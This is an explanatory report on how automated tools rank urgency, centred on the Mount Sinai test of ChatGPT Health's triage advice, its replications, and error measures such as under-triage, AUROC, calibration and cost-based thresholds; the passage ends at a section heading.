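# How Automated Decision-Support Tools Rank Urgency, and How They Fail on Extreme Cases

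## What urgency-ranking tools do and how they can be wrong

Automated decision-support tools that rank urgency take in information about a case, such as symptoms, sensor readings or a patient's record, and rate how soon somebody should act on it. This rating is called an *urgency ranking*. Hospitals, telephone advice lines, airliners and chemical plants all use such tools because more things need attention than the people on duty can deal with at once. Most cases are ordinary, so a tool that handles those well will look good on average, but it can still misrank many of the few cases in which delay kills a patient or wrecks a plant.

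### A chatbot, a cockpit and a control room

ChatGPT Health is the part of OpenAI's chatbot that answers questions about a user's own health. OpenAI began testing it in January 2026 and later opened it to adults in the United States, according to Engadget's *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*. The company writes in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that physicians' feedback shaped, among other things, "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested that kind of advice by making the tool choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. A person can act on a "D" without medical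 knowledge, but may have nobody nearby to notice if it is wrong.

Airliners present the ranking to pilots as colours, sounds and vibrations. *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, sorts alerts by how quickly the crew must notice and respond. A red warning calls for immediate awareness and response. An amber or yellow caution also calls for immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory may need no response.

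On an oil platform, a vessel called a separator splits the well's output into oil, gas and water. If the liquid in it rises too far, an alarm sounds in the control room. If the operator misses the alarm and the liquid reaches the next mark, the whole platform may stop producing. Each alarm has a priority so that the operator knows which to deal with first when several arrive together. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) bases priority on how bad the consequences would be without corrective action and how much time remains to take it. IEC 62682, the international standard for process-plant alarms, uses the same two factors, as quoted in ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021).

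Urgency depends on how much time there is to act, as well as on severity. A growing mole may be a melanoma, which can kill, but the Mount Sinai researchers gave that case a B because the patient has weeks to get it examined. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate similarly says that a high-priority alarm should leave the operator enough time to act. An alarm that has already triggered an automatic shutdown leaves no time to prevent anything, however serious its cause.

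### Levels, scores, probabilities and queues

All three of these tools assign each case a *level*, one of a few named categories with an action or a deadline attached. Levels are easy to act on, but the same level can mean different things in different places. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients* (Wyatt, Markussen and colleagues, 2024) compared two Norwegian hospitals that both sort emergency patients by colour. Red means "immediately" in both, but orange allows 10 minutes in Bergen and 20 in Trondheim, and green allows 120 minutes in one and 240 in the other. A level also doesn't show which of the cases within it are more urgent, which is presumably why the FAA rule requires a further order within the warnings and within the cautions "when necessary".

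A *score* is a number that rises with urgency and need not have any other meaning. In *Machine learning models predicting undertriage in telephone triage*, Inokuchi, Iwagami and colleagues (2022) built models of this kind for a Japanese service that sends doctors to people's homes outside hospital hours. Nurses take the calls and assign each caller an urgency level, and the models then estimate which callers the nurses have placed too low. Someone still has to choose the decision threshold, which is the score above which the service reacts. This is extra work, but it lets the service set the threshold low on a night with doctors to spare and higher on a busy one, which a ready-made level does not allow.

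A *probability* gives more information. If a tool gives each of 100 callers a 20% chance of an emergency and is well calibrated, about 20 of them will turn out to have one. The person using the tool can then weigh the chance against what is at stake, and treat a 2% chance of a heart attack differently from a 2% chance of a sprain. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 AI models that attach a probability to each triage category instead of answering in free text. From a few basic facts about each user, the best of them could decide for or against an emergency in about half of users at a 5% error margin. For the other half, the sensible course is *deferral*, in which the tool declines to rank the case and asks for more information or a human decision.

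The last form is a place in a *queue*. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas used real emergency records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to see first. Enough of these comparisons will rank a whole waiting room. A nurse can use the ranking to decide whom to call next, but not to judge how sick that patient is, because the first of five patients with sprained wrists has the same rank as the first of five with heart attacks. Moving one patient up the list also moves another down. In the Texas study, Alexander reports, a single stigmatising detail in the record was enough to push some high-risk patients down.

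Probabilities can be sorted into a queue or grouped into urgency levels using cut-offs, but they can't be recovered from the queue alone.

### Counting the errors

An evaluator checks whether a tool's ranking is wrong by comparing it with a *reference label*, which is the urgency level or outcome used to score the tool's answer. *Under-triage* means giving a case a lower urgency than its reference label, and *over-triage* means giving it a higher one. Both terms come from medicine, but they also apply to other kinds of alerts. For example, issuing a caution that should have been a warning is under-triage.

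Errors at either end of an urgency scale can go only one way. No label ranks above "go to the emergency room now", so any mistake on a case that should get that label is under-triage. Likewise, any mistake on a case that belongs at home is over-triage. A tool that picked among the four labels at random would under-triage about three in four emergencies, even with no bias towards lower urgency. High under-triage among the most urgent cases is dangerous whatever its cause, but it does not by itself show that a tool plays down danger.

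The remaining measures are easiest to explain with a small invented example. Suppose 1,000 people consult a tool that flags each case as an emergency or not, and 10 of those people have an emergency according to the reference label.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the case | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

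The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are true emergencies, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of true emergencies that the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-emergencies that it flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.) The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true emergencies, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5%. In this table, the two unflagged emergencies are under-triage and the 99 false alarms are over-triage.

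The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the positive predictive value. This tool raises a false alarm for only one in ten of the people who are fine, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms are false, because far more people are fine than not. If 100 of 1,000 people have an emergency, the same tool will flag 80 of them and 90 of the others, so its positive predictive value rises to 47%. A value measured on a test set full of emergencies is therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm will be right on a nurse's or pilot's ordinary day.

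Comparing tools by accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can favor a tool that never finds an emergency. A tool that answered "not an emergency" every time would miss all ten emergencies but be right about the other 990 people, so its accuracy would be 99%. The tool in the table gets 899 answers right, so its accuracy is only 89.9%.

Real services see a similar pattern. Among the callers Inokuchi and colleagues studied, fewer than 2% turned out to need an ambulance after a nurse had rated them less urgent. The best-scoring model flagged 71.9% of these under-triaged callers, but it also flagged 22.1% of the rest, so only about one in twenty of its flags (4.9%) was correct. Its overall accuracy works out at roughly 78%, against more than 98% for a model that never flagged anyone. Whether one correct flag in twenty is good enough depends on how the service responds to a flag,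 because sending an ambulance takes far more resources than making a second phone call.

### Three meanings of "tail"

People often call extreme cases the "tail", after the thin end of a statistical distribution. In this report, "tail" without a qualifier means the most severe cases. People also commonly use the word for rare or unusual cases and for the longest waits, and a tool may do well in one of these tails and badly in another.

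Severe cases need not be rare. Large emergency departments routinely see strokes. A severe case can also arrive with a very common complaint. In the Japanese data, nearly half of all callers reported common cold symptoms, which were also the most frequent complaint among under-triaged callers, reported by about a fifth of them. Contact-lens problems are usually mild, yet they were among the rarest complaints in this service, reported by only 3 of 19,114 callers.

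Before fitting their models, Inokuchi and colleagues removed complaint categories that fell below a cut-off of ten. Based on the published counts, this would exclude contact-lens problems, which matters little, but also seizures (2 callers) and penetrating injuries (4), where a wrong ranking could matter a great deal. The models kept cold symptoms, which had plenty of data, but the difficulty there is finding the few dangerously ill people among thousands with a cold.

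Long waits depend more on the queue than on the patient. Even with a perfect ranking, somebody has to wait longest, but if the ranking is right, that person can safely wait. If the ranking wrongly puts an emergency near the bottom of the list, one of the most severe cases is also among the last to be seen.

### Where reference labels come from

Everything in the table depends on how someone decided which ten people had an emergency. Wyatt and colleagues note that emergency medicine has no gold standard for urgency. Evaluators instead use expert judgement, written guidelines or what later happened to the patient.

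In the Japanese study, a doctor visited the caller at home and judged whether the patient needed an ambulance. This judgment is a good label because the doctor knew more than the nurse on the telephone. But the service sent doctors only to callers at the two middle levels of urgency. Callers whom the nurses had placed lower were directed to a clinic or hospital, so the study's count leaves out any emergencies among them, which might well have been the worst errors.

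Guidelines are a more consistent standard than individual doctors, but matching a guideline doesn't show that a tool ranked a patient correctly. A chatbot from the University of California San Diego follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In more than 30,000 simulated conversations, it picked the right flowchart about 84% of the time and followed the steps with over 99% accuracy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care*. Those figures measure agreement with the flowcharts, not whether the flowcharts are right for a particular patient. Sometimes the standard is another tool. Bontrup's best models triaged 72.1% of synthetic cases correctly, but on real cases the comparison was with an existing algorithm, and agreement fell to 56.1%. Because both the cases and the standard changed, the drop does not show how much harder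 real patients are to triage.

Later outcomes can misrepresent how urgent a case was, although they look more objective. Wyatt and colleagues counted patients as severely ill if they died within 24 hours, or went straight from the emergency department to intensive care, an operating theatre or coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries). But a patient with a broken ankle can also go straight to theatre without being in danger of dying, and the researchers suspect that their definition explains part of the apparent under-triage of orthopaedic and surgical patients. Successful treatment can cause the opposite error by making an urgent case look less urgent. Guidelines class anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can close the airway, as an emergency, and the Mount Sinai researchers gave it a D. Yet a patient who gets a red or orange level, receives prompt treatment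 and goes home from the emergency department would count as over-triaged in the Norwegian study, because it took discharge as the mark of low urgency, even though the prompt treatment helped make discharge possible.

Control room alarms can also be mislabelled. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm as something that should indicate a problem requiring the operator to act. Because reviewing thousands of alarms one by one is slow, the guidance also checks the overall mix of priorities, which can reveal a bad system without identifying any individual wrong alarm. About 5% of alarms should have high priority, and a much larger share suggests either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that somebody assigned the priorities wrongly.

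Experts who consult guidelines can still find more than one urgency level acceptable for a case. For the ChatGPT Health test, three physicians independently classified each vignette (a short written case), then agreed on a consensus, using published guidelines as support. They accepted two levels for 17 of the 39 scenarios, and in 14 of those the two were C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department). Appendicitis is one of the 14, so a tool that tells the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours is marked correct. An evaluator who accepted only D would record the same answer as a missed emergency.

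## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its replications

*Nature Medicine* published the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health in February 2026. News reports widely repeated its finding that the tool had under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The researchers, led by Ashwin Ramaswamy, also described an "inverted U", in which accuracy was high for moderately urgent cases and low for the least and most urgent ones. Other researchers have since tested other AI systems on the same vignettes and obtained rather different results for emergencies.

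### Sixty vignettes and 960 answers

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history. The other added objective data, meaning laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. The researchers put each of these 60 vignettes to the tool 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down. That makes 960 answers, which the team collected over three days in January. (The other nine of the 39 scenarios came later, during peer review.)

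The researchers tightly restricted how the tool could respond. They asked for a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence rating. They told it to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

For 15 of the 30 scenarios the physicians accepted a single level, and the accuracy figures by level cover only those.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
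|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies are accuracies, but some press reports took them for failure rates. TechBriefly (2026) wrote that the system misclassified 35% of non-urgent cases, when the true figure is 65%. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives 35% and 48% as error rates and then puts under-triage of emergencies at 52%, which is impossible if only 48% of those answers were wrong.

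Most errors on home-care cases came from vignettes without objective data. ChatGPT Health got 4.7% of those right, compared with 65.6% when the data were included. Some over-triage was also understandable. In one home-care scenario, a young adult has bright red rectal bleeding, and the tool ranked it above home care in 31 of 32 answers. The study's case list gives the diagnosis as haemorrhoids "vs colorectal concern", so advice to see a doctor is defensible. Similarly, 22 of the 35 over-triaged answers at level C concern a patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face. The correct diagnosis is Bell's palsy, which is not an emergency, but a stroke can also cause facial weakness.

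### The remark from a friend and the crisis banner

Of the four things the researchers varied, only the reassuring remark had a statistically significant effect, and only in the borderline scenarios, where the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels. Without the remark, 3.3% of those answers (8 of 240) differed from the tool's baseline answer. With it, the share roughly quadrupled to 13.3% (32 of 240). The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios. The odds ratio from the raw counts is about 4.5.

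The peer-review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the direction of all 40 changes, and only 21 were toward less urgent care. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026) and several other reports nevertheless describe the result as a shift in that direction. Only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lower acceptable level, so very few of the changes did harm by the researchers' own standard. In the clear-cut cases at levels C and D, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark than without it, but chance could easily explain the difference.

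Race, gender and trouble getting care had no significant effect either. The result for race is weak reassurance, as the researchers acknowledge, because the confidence interval runs from about half the odds of under-triage for Black patients to more than seven times the odds.

The tool also has a "Help is available" banner that links to a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested it on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, presented in 14 vignettes that produced 224 answers, and it appeared for only 4 of the vignettes. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette had no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner was clearly unreliable,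 but the counts hardly show an inversion. It appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) about patients who had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) about patients who hadn't, and 23 of those 25 came from a single scenario.

### Where the 51.6% comes from

The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from 33 of 64 answers, all about two patients. The first is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The second is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty and slightly nauseated. This patient has diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 answers and the DKA patient in 5 of 32. In all 33, it chose option C, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

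The tool's explanations for these answers often mentioned the danger. In the version with test results, the asthma patient has low oxygen, slightly raised carbon dioxide and a peak flow (the speed at which someone can blow air out) of 320 against a personal best of 520. The Mount Sinai researchers take this combination as a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail. The explanations repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. One described the situation as "unstable", but the tool still chose C. It also correctly identified "early or mild" DKA in the DKA patient and then recommended C, although the researchers note that any DKA is an emergency.

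All five DKA misses came in the version with laboratory results, not the one with symptoms alone. The researchers suggest that the model may give too much weight to normal lab values. That's plausible, but five answers about one patient are weak evidence, and the overall difference between the two versions for emergencies could easily be due to chance.

During peer review, one reviewer pointed out that the paper's main claim concerned emergencies, but only four of its clear-cut vignettes were emergencies. In response, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 answers. The researchers reported these results as a supplementary analysis and left them out of the headline rate. Across all six emergencies, the tool under-triaged in 33 of 192 answers,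 or about 17%.

One reason to keep the two groups apart is that the team ran the textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. That is a fair reason not to pool the results without comment. The researchers' main reason is medical. They separate "classic" emergencies, which have unmistakable findings, from "evolving" ones, whose urgency depends on where the illness is heading. The distinction makes clinical sense, but the researchers seem to have drawn it after seeing the results. Their evolving group also consists of only two patients. The tool ranked one of them correctly in 27 of 32 answers, so the weakness they report with evolving emergencies comes mostly from the other, a patient with asthma.

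The reviewer made much the same point in the second round, writing that the model "performs better than originally presented in emergency cases" if one takes the results together. The researchers agreed that asthma drove most of the under-triage and added a sentence saying that nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions. They also accepted a second objection, that counting 960 answers overstates the size of the test, because sixteen near-identical messages about one patient provide much less information than messages about sixteen patients. But they kept the 51.6% figure, and Mount Sinai told the public that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians judged to need emergency care, which is true only if the four textbook cases are excluded.

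The 17% isn't a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies either. Four textbook cases lowered the rate, which might well have been higher with four more cases as awkward as the asthma patient's. The figure also leaves out the twelve borderline scenarios in the main test where the physicians accepted either C or D. The tool scored 99.5% on those, with a C counted as correct.

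### The same vignettes in four formats

OpenAI objected to the test's format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also said that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access to it at the time (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026).

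*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this objection. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 vignettes in their plainest form, without the reassuring remark or the obstacle to getting care. Each model received each case in four formats. Two used the original wording, and two used a rewrite in the style of a patient's message, which a physician had checked for changes in content or urgency. When a model answered in free text, two other language models judged which triage letter its answer matched.

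| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The four emergency vignettes describe the asthma and DKA patients in two versions each, and Mount Sinai's 51.6% figure comes from the same vignettes. Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points between formats, but under-triage of these emergencies varied threefold, so comparing only overall accuracy would make format seem unimportant.

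The judges scored every free-text "miss" as C, meaning care within 24–48 hours. When the DKA patient described only symptoms, the models typically responded that this looked like DKA and recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. For the asthma patient without test results, they recommended care within hours at an urgent care clinic or emergency department. The Mount Sinai scale has no level for "today", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they scored same-day advice as C, which is slower than what the models had recommended.

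Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate depends on the output format and on converting prose answers back into one of four letters. They acknowledge that each format produced a separate answer, so a model may really have recommended slower care when it wrote in prose. Their discussion nevertheless calls the advice "identical" across two of the formats, which by their own account they can't establish. A patient told "Check your ketones, and go if they are high" has to test before deciding whether to go, unlike one told "go to the ER now".

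Another weak point is that the judges disagreed about 11.5% of the free-text answers to the rewritten messages. For the DKA patient without test results, one judge counted 3 of 12 answers as D and the other counted 6. A physician on the team then reviewed 24 answers, most of them chosen to be difficult, and looked again at 15 that involved some disagreement. On all 15, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended. But the physician's own view of the right level fell within Mount Sinai's accepted range on only 6, and the physician didn't think the asthma patient needed a D. One doctor's opinion doesn't overturn a label that three others chose with asthma guidelines to consult, especially as those three agreed closely with each other across the whole set, but 28 of the 33 misses depend on that label.

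The team also didn't test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where they work. They used general models through the companies' programming interfaces. They ran only one variant of each vignette, while the 51.6% pools sixteen, so the right comparison for their 17% is ChatGPT Health's record on the same four plain vignettes, of which it missed one.

When the asthma patient described only symptoms, the six models usually did not choose D in any of the three formats. Together they chose it in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, 2 of 12 with a single-letter answer, and none of 12 in free text. This pattern is not unique to ChatGPT Health. It could be a dangerous mistake or a defensible reading of a patient who can still talk normally, depending on whether D is the correct label.

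An earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. It reported a smaller study with 17 scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models scored 70.1% on patient-style messages with free answers and 63.6% under the exam-style rules. On one asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the letter for emergency care only 0, 4 and 6 times out of 25. In the newer and more careful study, free text made emergency under-triage worse. The current version says that the earlier claim does not hold in general and that the first study changed several things at once. Format clearly affects the score, but nobody can yet predict whether a given format will raise or lower it.

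Instructions had a similar effect. In a single run, the team told the models to reason like an experienced triage clinician. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0%, the best result on the 60 vignettes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, the worst.

### What happens after the first message

About 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on information missing from the prompt, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included a question for the patient. In ordinary use, the patient would reply and the advice might change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard all four of their formats, including free text, as unrealistic because each stops after the first answer. They recommend tests in which the researchers write the patient's replies in advance.

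OpenAI's reply implies that follow-up questions would have improved the results, but the Mount Sinai researchers argue that neat clinical summaries are the best case and real patients would do worse. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios and asked what care they would seek, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three AI models for as long as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

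When given the full scenarios directly, the models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models chose the right level in fewer than 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. Every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate urgency.

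The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. Sometimes the problem was in the model's responses. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

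The participants could write as many messages as they wanted, so a chance to ask follow-up questions does not by itself make the advice safe, which counts against OpenAI's reply. But Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer models may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were also acting out a written case, and someone with real chest pain may behave differently. The published averages cover all ten scenarios together, so they don't show whether emergencies suffered more than mild cases.

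Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real participants. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it chose the right level 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants' rate, and its results in each scenario only weakly predicted theirs.

Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California San Francisco, discusses the trial and the Mount Sinai test together in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He concludes that language models do well with a classic case presentation but may be unsafe with incomplete information, and that patients should not use them for triage yet. The trial supports the first conclusion better than the Mount Sinai test does, because in that test ChatGPT Health missed the asthma patient almost as often with full test results as without.

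### OpenEvidence and other systems

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave all 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that retrieves source material before it answers. Two of them had also worked on the Mount Sinai test. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, about a quarter of ChatGPT Health's rate, and over-triaged 68.0% of the home-care cases, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did. It under-triaged 25% of the emergencies presented without objective data and none of those presented with it.

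OpenEvidence also deferred in 65 of the 960 answers, declining to give a level. It did so only for patients at the less urgent levels who had described symptoms without any test results. Jia and colleagues left those answers out when they calculated an accuracy of 71.3% on the clear-cut cases. Counting the refusals as wrong lowers accuracy to about 67%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66.2%, even though the two tools differed by a factor of four on missed emergencies.

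The reassuring remark made no measurable difference to OpenEvidence's answers (odds ratio 1.08), but it can greatly change those of other systems, even in clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on all sixteen variants of the DKA case without test results. The model chose emergency care in 8 of 8 answers without the remark and 1 of 8 with it. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all sixteen. The remark's effect seems to depend on the chatbot, so ChatGPT Health's steadiness on clear-cut cases doesn't show that other chatbots would be equally steady.

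Studies with different vignettes also give mixed results. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time. They generally recognised patients who needed the emergency department and more often confused home care with a routine appointment. But half of the vignettes were emergencies, so a model that tended to choose the emergency department would have done well. Newer models than those in the Mount Sinai test still under-triaged some breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

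Users can't rely on a model's stated confidence to spot wrong answers. ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared once the Mount Sinai researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the vignettes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency.

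### How much of the inverted U is left

The finding for the least urgent cases has held up so far. ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence both ranked about two in three home-care cases too high. But this finding is based on only four scenarios, and missing test results explain much of it. Ranking these cases too high may also be a sensible policy, depending on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm.

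The evidence that accuracy drops for emergencies is much weaker. With the four textbook cases included, ChatGPT Health got 83% of its answers about emergencies right, compared with 77% at level C, so accuracy doesn't drop. Without them it does, but the drop comes from two patients, and mostly from one. OpenEvidence got 87.5% of its answers about the same emergencies right, so even for those two patients the drop is not a general property of medical chatbots.

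Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest, as one of their reviewers had proposed, that models may favor the middle of the scale because extreme cases are rare in their training data. Their test provides no evidence about training data, and the explanation does not fit the results well. Strokes and aortic dissections are at least as extreme as a worsening asthma attack, yet the tool ranked all of them correctly.

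The test supports a narrower conclusion that is still worrying. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health told a patient with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 28 of 32 attempts, even when the message included the test results that three physicians took as grounds for an emergency visit. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved in the study, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes". He may be right, but results from two patients and one product aren't enough to establish that.

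## Ranking, probability and the decision threshold

A tool that sends too few emergencies to hospital may be unable to distinguish them from milder cases, or it may distinguish them well but have too high a cut-off for recommending the emergency room. Both faults can produce the same number of missed patients, but poor ranking requires a better model, while a misplaced cut-off only has to be moved. Two studies by researchers with ties to Microsoft, one of them on the ChatGPT Health vignettes, suggest that misplaced cut-offs explain many of the triage errors that chatbots make.

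### Order, probability and cut-off

*Discrimination* is how well a tool ranks more urgent cases above less urgent ones, regardless of the exact scores it gives them. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Suppose a tool scores two emergencies at 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-emergencies at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The emergency has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an emergency and a non-emergency, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores.

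AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off is lowered in steps, starting from one so high that the tool flags nobody. Lowering the cut-off catches more emergencies but usually raises more false alarms. Because the AUROC measures the area under the whole curve, it doesn't depend on which cut-off is used.

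*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination, calibration and the decision threshold can each fail while the other two are fine. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 callers, 20 have a 60% chance of an emergency, 80 have a 25% chance and 900 have a 1% chance, so on average 41 will have one. The service regards a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the right threshold is 0.09, as the next part explains.

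| Tool | AUROC | Threshold | Emergencies found (of 41) | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 0.86 | 0.09 | 32 | 68 | 158 |
| Every probability divided by ten | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 410 |
| Correct probabilities, threshold too high | 0.86 | 0.50 | 12 | 8 | 298 |
| Average risk (0.041) for everyone | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 410 |

Dividing every probability by ten doesn't change the order of the callers or the AUROC. But a caller with a true risk of 0.6 now gets 0.06, which is below the threshold, and the tool refers nobody. With a threshold of 0.50, the tool misses 29 emergencies even though its probabilities are correct. The tool in the last row gives every caller a probability of 4.1%. It is perfectly calibrated, because 4.1% of the callers do have an emergency, but it can't rank them by risk.

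A tool with a high AUROC can also badly misrank an extreme case. If it ranks 19 of 20 emergencies above every non-emergency and the twentieth below all of them, its AUROC is still 0.95.

### The threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency, and let R be the *cost ratio*, the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of a false alarm. Count a false alarm as 1, a missed emergency as R and a correct decision as 0. Referring the patient costs 1 if there is no emergency, which is 1 − p on average. Not referring costs R if there is one, which is pR on average. Referring is therefore cheaper when

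1 − p < pR, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + R).

If the two errors are equally bad (R = 1), the threshold is 0.50. It falls to 0.17 for R = 5 and to 0.09 for R = 10. Conversely, a threshold t implies R = (1 − t)/t, so someone who refers patients only above 0.91 is acting as if a needless visit were ten times as bad as a missed emergency. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for errors with different costs, credits Elkan (2001) for this method of minimising the expected cost of errors.

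The formula assumes that p is calibrated. If a tool's probabilities are all ten times too low, the rule "refer above 0.09" refers only cases with a true risk above 0.9. This treats a needless visit as about nine times as bad as a missed emergency, the opposite of what the service intended.

Medicine alone can't settle R, since a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may reasonably choose different values. With more than two levels of urgency, each kind of mistake needs its own weight. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 synthetic fever cases based on records from Nigerian primary health centres. For each case, the models had to choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them today and referring them now. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose "refer today" for 77 of the 100 emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "refer now" for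 all 100 emergencies, but also for 51 of the 60 patients who should have been referred today. Llama's sensitivity is 100% if an evaluator counts "refer today" as safe for an emergency, and 23% if only "refer now" counts.

Gabriel and Olawuyi, who work for a company that runs a triage platform, report that a different option has the lowest total penalty under each of three sets of error penalties. For the "balanced" set they name Llama 3.3 70B, but multiplying their error counts by their penalties gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lower total. The best choice still depends on the penalties, because a hospital with no spare beds would weigh Llama's 77 downgrades against Claude's 51 upgrades differently from a hospital with plenty.

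### Recovering a cost ratio from decisions

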